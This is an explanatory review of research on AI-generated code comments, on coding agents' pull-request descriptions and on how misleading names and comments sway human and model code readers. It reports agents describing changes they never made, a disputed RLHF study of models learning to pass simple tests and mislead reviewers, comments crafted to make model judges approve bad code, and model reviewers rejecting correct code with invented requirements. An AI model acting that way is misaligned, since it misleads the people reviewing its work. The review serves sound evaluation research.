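*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI-written comments in eight established open-source projects, including Kafka and pandas. The study used eight detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text, mostly from how predictable the words are. The share of comments they flagged stayed fairly stable between 2021 and 2025.

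That is surprising for a period in which AI coding tools went from new to commonplace, and the most likely explanation is that the detectors didn't measure AI use very well. In a test on comments from files last modified before 2021, the best detector wrongly flagged 16% and the worst 56%. In one project, Zap, three detectors flagged nearly every comment. Most of the flagged comments that the researchers examined there contained text such as authorship and licence terms, which is very predictable because people copy it from file to file.

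Ji and colleagues warn against treating the early figures as evidence of AI use, and they describe all their results as indirect. They didn't check whether any of the comments were true. Pull request descriptions provide better evidence of how accurate agents' writing is in real projects.

### Scoring the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests

A person reviewing a pull request usually reads its description before the code, so in Brooks's terms the description supplies the first hypothesis. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) measured how well descriptions matched the changes in 23,247 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Codex wrote 72% of the requests. They come from a public collection covering late December 2024 to early August 2025, so they reflect earlier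 versions of the agents.

The researchers gave each description a score between 0 and 1, made up of three parts:

- *Scope* (30%) compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed.
- *File type* (40%) checks whether the kinds of file mentioned, such as tests or documentation, are among those changed.
- *Task type* (30%) checks whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as fixing a bug.

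They counted a request as mismatched if it scored below 0.61. A constructed example shows which errors this can catch. The values for each part are only illustrative:

| Description | Actual change | Scope | File type | Task type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adds tests for the date parser" | Changes the parser but no tests | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| "Fixes removal of duplicates from orders" | Removes only adjacent duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
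| "Renames the client class" | Does so correctly in 40 files | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The first request counts as mismatched whatever the other two parts of its score are, because a file-type value of zero limits the total to 0.60. The second has the same fault as the earlier function `remove_duplicates`, but gets full marks because no part of the score depends on what the code does. The third description is accurate but short, and the score wrongly counts it as mismatched. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss subtle mismatches and penalise concise descriptions.

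### What the 1.7% rate leaves out

By this measure, 406 of the requests (1.7%) were mismatched. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and below 1% for the other three agents.

To test the score, two of the researchers read 600 requests and judged whether the descriptions matched. The score's precision was 0.742 and its recall 0.548, so about a quarter of the requests it flagged were false alarms, and it missed 45% of the real mismatches. These figures are consistent with 23 mismatches caught, 19 missed and eight false alarms.

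If the same precision and recall held for all 23,247 requests, about 300 of the 406 flagged requests would be real mismatches and the score would have missed another 250. The true mismatch rate would then be about 2.4%.

The real rate could also be higher. The researchers picked the 600 requests to cover the full range of scores, and flagged requests were about three times as common among them as in the whole collection, which makes recall look better than it would in a random sample. Of the 569 requests that the score did not flag, 19 (3.3%) were mismatched. If that proportion held for all unflagged requests, the score would have missed about 760 mismatched requests, and the overall rate would be 4.6%. This second estimate is probably too high, because the sample is also likely to contain more borderline cases than usual. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that the real rate is higher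 than 1.7%.

All these figures cover only clear mismatches. The researchers treated a partly accurate description as a match when they calculated the rate.

Gong and colleagues also tried a small language model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. It flagged 60% of all requests, but only 8% of the flagged requests in the sample were real mismatches.

### Descriptions of changes that the agent never made

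The researchers then sorted by type 432 requests they had read and judged to be wholly or partly mismatched. The most common type, at 45.4%, was what they call "phantom changes", where the description includes changes the agent didn't make. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or unfinished. Five other types made up the rest.

These are shares of the 432 mismatches that the researchers annotated, not of all mismatches or pull requests. Most of the 432 came from pull requests that the score had flagged, and the score is especially good at detecting descriptions that mention tests when no test file has changed. Phantom changes may therefore make up a smaller share of the mismatches that the score missed.

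The agents also differed in the types of mismatch they produced. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's annotated mismatches. Omissions were the most common type for Cursor (52.8%) and Devin (41.0%), while Codex's mismatches were mostly omissions (41.9%) and placeholder text (39.8%).

A description can mislead a reviewer in two main ways, by claiming a change that wasn't made or by omitting one that was. A reviewer who reads about a new test can look for it and find that it isn't there. When the description omits a change, the reviewer doesn't know to look for it, much like readers of the incomplete documentation in Letovsky and Soloway's study. They have to notice the change in the code itself, which takes longer in a large pull request.

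### Why maintainers accepted so few mismatched requests

Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in AI agents. The figures for each agent make that explanation less convincing:

| Agent | Mismatched requests | Accepted | Accepted among the agent's other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
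| Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All five | 406 | 28.3% | 80.0% |
| All except Copilot | 172 | 62% | 82.5% |

The last row is calculated from the published figures. Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from about 52 percentage points to 20. If maintainers had accepted each agent's mismatched requests at that agent's usual rate, they would have accepted about 281 of the 406. They accepted 115, and Copilot accounts for roughly 131 of the 166-request shortfall.

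Copilot's way of working may explain much of this. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a maintainer assigns it a reported problem, and Copilot works on it and opens the pull request by itself. Some requests seem to have been left unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a request contains any changes at all, and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" ("work in progress") or phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A description written at that stage is a plan, like a comment written before its code. If the agent then stops, the request still describes changes that are mostly or entirely missing.

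A maintainer has no reason to accept an empty pull request, even if its description is honest, so closing one doesn't show that the maintainer noticed a false statement or lost trust in the agent. The published figures don't show how many of Copilot's 234 mismatched pull requests were empty. But phantom changes were common among the 234 and only eight were accepted, so unfinished work is more likely than careful reading by reviewers to have caused most of the gap.

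Among the other agents, only Codex shows a statistically significant difference. Maintainers may have rejected its mismatched requests because of the descriptions, or because an agent that describes changes carelessly also tends to write careless code. A statistical analysis that adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change still found a link between mismatches and rejection. It did not adjust for differences between projects, which could matter. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) draws on the same collection but covers only projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Maintainers of those projects accepted 61% of requests, compared with 79% in Gong and colleagues' broader set.

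Mismatched requests that maintainers accepted took an average of 55.8 hours from opening to acceptance, compared with 16.0 hours for other accepted requests. Nobody was necessarily working on a request for most of that time, although Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per request.

### Did reviewers catch the subtler mismatches?

The study provides no direct evidence on this. A pull request whose description names the right files but misstates what the code does gets a high score, so it falls in the group with the 80.0% acceptance rate. The 19 mismatches that the score missed in the sample would also be in that group.

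Excluding Copilot's requests, maintainers accepted 107 of the 172 that the score flagged, which is discouraging. Some of these were false alarms, and others may have contained good code with a poor description, which a maintainer could reasonably accept. Cursor's mismatches were mostly omissions, and maintainers accepted its mismatched requests nearly as often as its others, although 31 requests are too few to rule out a real difference.

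Many requests may have received little review. The mismatched ones averaged 0.42 reviews and 0.37 comments each, and the others averaged 0.74 and 0.64, so at least 58% of the mismatched requests and 26% of the others had no recorded review. A maintainer can read a change carefully without leaving a review, but acceptance alone isn't evidence that anyone read it carefully.

### Whether comments make people accept AI-written code

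Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked 173 programmers to solve a short JavaScript problem, first alone and then with the help of a prepared solution written by ChatGPT. Half of the prepared solutions had comments. The researchers measured how similar each programmer's final code was to the solution, ignoring comments.

Programmers used more of the AI's code when it had comments. The effect was modest, probably about a third of a standard deviation, and its p-value was 0.027, so it was statistically significant but not overwhelmingly so. More expert programmers were influenced as much as anyone else, as far as the experiment could tell. (The paper gives the p-value for the whole statistical model as 0.46, but the other figures imply 0.046.)

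Li and colleagues suggest that comments make code easier to understand, and that experts may also see them as a sign of quality. They cite an experiment by Börstler and Paech in which comments made code seem more readable regardless of how good the comments were. If experts do see comments this way, a false comment could have the same effect as a true one.

However, every solution in this experiment was correct, so the programmers who copied more of the code were right to do so. The experiment shows that comments encourage people to use AI-written code, but it didn't test whether they do so when the code is wrong. A follow-up could test this by adapting one of the five problems, removing duplicates from a sorted list, which only requires comparing neighbouring items. It could give people the same solution for an unsorted list, where it can miss duplicates, with and without a comment.

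Kaufman and Murali had 86 programmers judge assertions written by AI models, half of which were wrong. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about what guessing would give. They were equally confident about both kinds.

The most deceptive assertion was for a function that returns the values two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. In this version, `ret` is the function's result:

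```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The expression `ret.count(value) == 1` checks for repeats, but in the wrong list. If `l1` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `l2` is `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`. The assertion builds its own list from `l1`, which contains 1 twice, and compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]`, so it rejects a correct answer. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

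Programmers who wrongly accepted an assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who correctly rejected one took 123 seconds. This fits Brooks's account of where programmers stop checking. But on average, programmers judged both correct and wrong assertions about equally well with and without comments.

The two experiments are compatible. Li and colleagues measured how much code people used, while Kaufman and Murali asked people outright whether something was correct, which probably made them more careful. A programmer accepting an agent's work at the end of a workday may be closer to the situation Li and colleagues studied.

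People's stated trust also predicts their behavior poorly. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants decided whether to follow an AI system's recommendation to accept or reject a code change. Those who saw the most detailed explanations reported the most trust in the system but rejected its recommendations more often. The explanations may have given them something specific to disagree with. The experiment did not compare correct recommendations with flawed ones, so it can't show whether they were right to disagree.

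### Training that may reward convincing mistakes

If people approve code because it looks right, training a model on their approval could teach it to write code that looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024; not the Wen who studied Java comments) reported an early test of this idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually using a second model that imitates the ratings.

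In the programming part of the study, ten students had up to ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before the training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards. After the training, the model's programs were rarely more correct, but they passed the students' tests more often. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated structure.

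Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train the programming model on, so they rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because they had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests. The model became good at passing simple tests, and people who relied on such tests made more mistakes. When the researchers rewarded the model for full correctness instead, its wrong programs misled people far less often. The researchers didn't study persuasive comments.

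Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the original code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They didn't rerun the other experiments, so we don't know what those would show, but the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is no longer good evidence about how ordinary training affects models.

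Chandna and colleagues dispute the evidence that training a model to win people's approval had led it to mislead them. They don't question the general argument that such training gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

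## Language models as code readers misled by names and comments

Programmers now use language models to review code as well as to write it. A second reader is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose a person and a model each miss 30% of the faults in a set of changes. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% will get past both. If the same names and comments mislead both, close to 30% could get past both, and the model's approval would make the person more confident.

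Models learn from code in which names usually match behaviour, so names are reasonable evidence of what code does. To measure how much models rely on names, researchers have to test them on code whose names don't match its behaviour.

### Giving a program another program's names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) used a method called Face/Off, which renames a program's variables and functions without changing its behaviour. They compared the original names with three kinds of replacement: names of similar meaning, meaningless names such as `func0` and `var0`, and misleading names from another program chosen at random. They did not rename outside functions, because doing so could break the program.

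In one task, the model had to finish an incomplete function. Here is one function with its original names and with misleading ones:

```python
# Original names
def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers: list[float]) -> float:
    mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)

# Names from another program
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The finished function should return the average distance of the numbers from their mean, which is 1 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote correct code when the names were original or meaningless. With the misleading names, it wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference, which is 0 for the same list. It did this even though the line it had to continue from calculates a mean.

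All four large models in this task did worst with misleading names. They completed 62% to 88% of the functions correctly with the original names, 58% to 89% with meaningless names, and 41% to 73% with misleading ones. But following the name of an unfinished function isn't obviously a mistake, because the name may be the best evidence of what the author wanted. Finished code is a fairer test because its behavior doesn't depend on what the names suggest.

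### Choosing between two descriptions

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues showed models finished code with two descriptions and asked which one matched. One was the code's true description, and the other belonged to the program that had supplied the misleading names. The models all date from 2024:

| Model | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
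| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

A misleading name removes the information in the original name and adds false information. The middle column separates these two effects. GPT-4o-mini did as well with meaningless names as with the original ones, so it could choose correctly from the code alone. Its accuracy fell, by 23 percentage points, only when the names suggested the other description, so the false information must have caused the drop.

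The misleading names could have lowered GPT-4o-mini's score to 76% by confusing the model rather than by steering it towards the other program. It would have got the same score if it had guessed on about 47% of the questions and answered the rest as well as usual. The errors can't rule this out, because there were only two options and every wrong answer was therefore the other program's description. Names from a third program, matching neither description, would have been a useful control.

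The summaries that models wrote in a separate task suggest that misleading names steer models towards the other program. When the names were misleading, the summaries were still closest to the true description, but they were closer to the other program's description than to an unrelated one. General confusion would not produce that difference.

Avidan and Feitelson also concluded that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones, based on how a few developers explained Java methods. Shen and colleagues have far more data for models, but their misleading names came from random programs, whereas `searchChars` was an honest attempt to describe a variable.

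### What a summary score measures

Shen and colleagues also scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a human description. GPT-4o-mini's summaries scored 17.8 out of 100 when the code had its original names, 14.4 with meaningless names and 13.7 with misleading ones.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a model understood the code. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries scored 15.0 both when the researchers shuffled every word and symbol of the code into random order and when they left the code intact but made its names meaningless. A model can apparently get most of the score by picking out topical words, so a lower score after renaming may only mean that those words are gone.

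Function names affected the summaries most. Replacing a single function name lowered the average score to 16.8, compared with 18.5 for a parameter name and 19.0 for a local variable name, even though function names appeared least often in the code. Programmers in Crosby and colleagues' experiment also rated the function header as the most informative line.

### Attempts to make models rely less on names

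Shen and colleagues tried two remedies in the prompt. They showed models examples of renamed code with correct answers, and told them that the names might be wrong and should be replaced with neutral ones before answering. Several summary scores improved, but no prompt closed the gap between results on code with original names and code with misleading ones.

They also retrained three small models on code with meaningless names. For one of them, CodeT5, this raised the summary score on misleading names from 11.7 to 15.0 but lowered the score on original names from 22.6 to 20.9. Training on an equal mixture of original and meaningless names left the score on original names almost unchanged at 22.7, but raised the score on misleading names only to 12.3. The models learned to rely less on all names, including good ones.

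An ordinary program could replace the names before the model sees the code. In the two-description test, this would have restored GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 98.98%. But such a program can't distinguish good names from bad ones, so it would remove both. A reviewer could instead run the model on both the original and the renamed code and investigate where its answers differ, although Shen and colleagues did not test this.

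### A task where names made little difference

Shen and colleagues also asked models to identify a variable's type, such as number, text or list. They chose 317 variables whose types were clear from the surrounding code, then gave each a meaningless name or a name that suggested the wrong type.

GPT-4o-mini identified 82.6% of the types when the code had its original names, 79.5% when the names were meaningless and 84.9% when they were misleading. The other two models' scores changed by at most about three percentage points, and no model did significantly better or worse with either kind of new name than with the originals.

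The researchers concluded that names matter less when the nearby code is enough to give the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the code was also enough in the two-description test, where misleading names did a lot of harm. The type test changed only one name in each program, while the two-description test changed nearly all of them. It may also be easier to find a single decisive line, such as `x = []`, than to work out what a whole function does. A version of the type test that changed every name would help separate these explanations.

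### Results from newer models

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested larger and mostly newer models. GPT-4o's summaries of Python classes scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without them, as judged by GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3's score fell from 87.7 to 76.7. When the names were removed from a class that implemented the game Minesweeper, GPT-4o described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game.

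Some of this loss is unavoidable, since the names may be the only clue to a program's subject. Predicting a program's output is a better test of whether the model can follow the code, because the answer doesn't depend on names at all. These are the results for 96 fairly complex contest programs:

| Model | Original | Numbered names | Look-alike names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 82.3% |
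| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 97.2% |

The look-alike names, which were strings of nearly identical characters, did the most harm to every model. Misleading names did less harm than numbered ones to GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and slightly more to the other two. This differs from the Face/Off results, probably because of the task. A model that works through a program step by step has to tell its variables apart, and it can do that with a false name as long as the name is distinctive.

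Memory may also explain part of the drop. The researchers changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs changed too. GPT-4o still gave the old output 13 times with the original names, five times with look-alike names and twice with misleading names. Familiar names apparently helped it recall published answers, so some of the original scores overstate how well models follow code.

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model in these studies, in March and April 2026. The model corrected the wrong names in every test on readable code, but there were only a few of these tests, each run once. When it reconstructed two programs that had been deliberately made hard to read, it carried wrong names over into the new code in all 13 standard runs.

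The model often described an operation correctly in its explanation but used a wrong name for it in the code, as it did in 15 of 17 runs on one of the programs. For example, it could call a force `attraction` while its own comment described repulsion. Unlike the developers who misread `replaceChars` because they believed its name, the model identified what the code did, but it still passed the false name on to the next reader.

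Telling the model to check the names made no difference in 12 runs. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked it to write a fresh implementation instead, the wrong names appeared in at most one run in five. The model may have treated the first request as translation, where keeping the original names is reasonable. One person designed the tests and judged the explanations, knowing which names were wrong.

### The same programs given to students and models

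Differences between tasks make most comparisons between models and people unsafe. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, avoided this problem by giving small language models the same 20 Python and JavaScript functions that 50 computer science students had read in an earlier experiment. Both had to predict the exact output. This table includes the two best of the seven models, both from 2025:

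| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Least experienced students | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Intermediate students | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Misleading names lowered the students' accuracy by about two percentage points overall and the two models' accuracy by 11 or 12. The better model's accuracy fell from 58% to 38% in JavaScript and from 70% to 65% in Python.

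The most experienced students did better with misleading names, which is the most surprising result. The researchers suggest that these students relied less on names and more on the code's structure. But the students' percentages match 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with misleading ones. Even if every answer were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

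The models were also tiny by current standards, and their scores are averages over many prompts, some of which deliberately limited their reasoning. The comparison shows that these models handled misleading names worse than the students did, but not that language models in general do.

The misleading names did not consistently make the models more confident in their wrong answers, either. Average confidence in wrong answers was higher with misleading names than with meaningless ones on 24 problems and lower on 26.

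### False comments and step-by-step reasoning

A false comment can affect a model even when the answer depends only on the code. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, asked models to predict the output of programs after adding false comments beside loops, conditions and other statements. In a separate test, they added one plausible but wrong hint about the result. GPT-4o's scores on 479 questions from early 2025 depended heavily on whether it worked through the code before answering:

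| Comments in the program | Immediate answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 94.4% |
| False comments | 45.7% | 87.5% |
| False comments, with an instruction to ignore comments | 45.9% | 89.4% |
| Wrong hint | 47.3% | 94.8% |

Telling GPT-4o to ignore comments made almost no difference when it answered immediately. Having it work through the calculation step by step removed the effect of the wrong hint and reduced the damage from false comments by more than half.

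Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not always harder to mislead. At its high-effort setting, OpenAI's o3-mini answered every question correctly when the code had no comments. With wrong hints, its accuracy fell by 28 percentage points, even though its reasoning became more than three times as long on average. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also became nearly three times as long, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. Both models seem to have spent the extra reasoning on the conflict between the hint and the code, but o3-mini often followed the hint.

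### Comments that describe the bug

A model repairing code has to infer what the code was supposed to do, so an accurate comment can help a lot. Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, trained two small models to repair Java methods. They had GPT-3.5 write five comments for each method, describing, for example, what the method did, how it worked and why it existed. These comments were based on the corrected method, which a programmer fixing a bug wouldn't have.

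The researchers counted a repair as successful only if it exactly matched the developers' own, which lowers the scores by excluding other valid repairs. The smaller model, CodeT5+, repaired 3.3% of methods when trained and tested without comments, and 9.8% when trained and tested with them. GPT-4.1, which received no special training, repaired 6.1% without comments and 8.6% with them.

The benefit disappeared when the comments came from the faulty code. The version of CodeT5+ trained with comments repaired 2.7% of methods with these comments and 2.8% without any. The version trained without comments repaired 2.9% with them and 3.3% without. The researchers say such comments can mislead a model, but the drops are small, and the results show more clearly that the comments did not help.

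A comment written from faulty code will match the code, including the fault. Asking a model to document old code before repairing it could therefore hide evidence of a bug, unless the model has a separate description of what the code should do.

Pan and colleagues found something similar when models wrote new code. Comments from stronger models' correct solutions helped weaker models. When the four weaker models were asked to write such comments themselves, three didn't improve and the fourth gained at most about 24% of that benefit. Comments therefore help most when they contain something the reader couldn't work out alone.

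Even an accurate comment can lead a model to repair a bug incorrectly. Vitale and colleagues describe a method that saved an answer and then announced the result as an "event". The bug was an unnecessary line that stored the answer's identifier in the event. Part of a comment correctly stated that the method stored any error in the event. The model replaced the faulty line with one that stored the whole answer there, which caused a similar problem. When the researchers deleted that part of the comment, the model produced the right repair.

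### Models that grade code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested models as judges of whether a program solved a given problem. For each of five programming languages, they collected correct and incorrect solutions to 200 contest problems. They then changed only the comments or variable names, or added code that the program never used. These are some of GPT-4o's results for Python, with an average calculated from the published figures:

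| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| False comments about what it does | 60.5% | 82.5% | 71.5% |
| A comment calling the code correct | 92.2% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| A comment calling the author a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Long random variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% | 71.4% |

False descriptions made GPT-4o reject 24 percentage points more of the correct programs and 19 points more of the wrong ones, so its average accuracy hardly changed. The comments mainly made it stricter or more lenient.

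A single approval from a model is less reliable if a comment has made the model lenient. Someone could also write such comments deliberately to get bad code approved, which is a good reason not to let a model approve code on its own.

The models had to judge only whether each program solved the problem, so false comments had no bearing on the answer, though a human reviewer might reasonably object to them. The effect of the random names is harder to explain, since they made GPT-4o more willing to accept wrong programs. The researchers suggest that models may treat long, unfamiliar names as a sign of sophistication, but they didn't test that explanation.

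When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to write test cases before giving its verdict, false comments lowered its acceptance of correct Python programs by 3 percentage points instead of 11. But it also accepted only 64% of correct programs that had no false comments, down from 80%, so it became less sensitive to the comments partly by becoming stricter overall.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

Models also find faults that don't exist when nobody has tampered with the names or comments. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models a written requirement and a Python function and asked whether the function met it. Each function came in a correct version and a faulty one. The prompt asked for a verdict alone, for a verdict and an explanation, or for an explanation and a repair as well. These are the results on HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming problems:

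| Model | What the prompt asked for | Correct code rejected | Faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | Verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Verdict, explanation and repair | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict and explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict, explanation and repair | 36.0% | 0.6% |

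Asking for an explanation made both models reject more correct code, whereas working step by step improved accuracy in *CodeCrash*. The difference may be due to the order of the answer. Jin and Chen asked for the verdict first, so the model had to justify one it had already given. The longest prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair only if the answer was no, which may have suggested that no was expected.

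GPT-4o accepted 37% of the wrong Python programs in Moon and colleagues' experiment but only 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval functions in the other study. The first set consisted of failed contest entries, while the second contained bugs that researchers had planted, which may be easier to spot. The prompts also differed, so a reviewer's error rate on one set of programs does not reliably predict its error rate on another.

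Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 model explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the model claimed in general terms that the logic was wrong, often without giving an example. In another 14%, it added a requirement of its own. Some of the written requirements may have been open to interpretation. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most explanations described supposed errors in what the code did, which a developer would have to investigate.

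A developer can check such a claim by asking the model for an input that makes the program fail, then running the program on that input. Jin and Chen propose a more automatic check that runs both the original code and the model's suggested repair on the same tests. If the original passes and the tests cover the disputed behaviour, the developer has good reason to doubt the model's objection.
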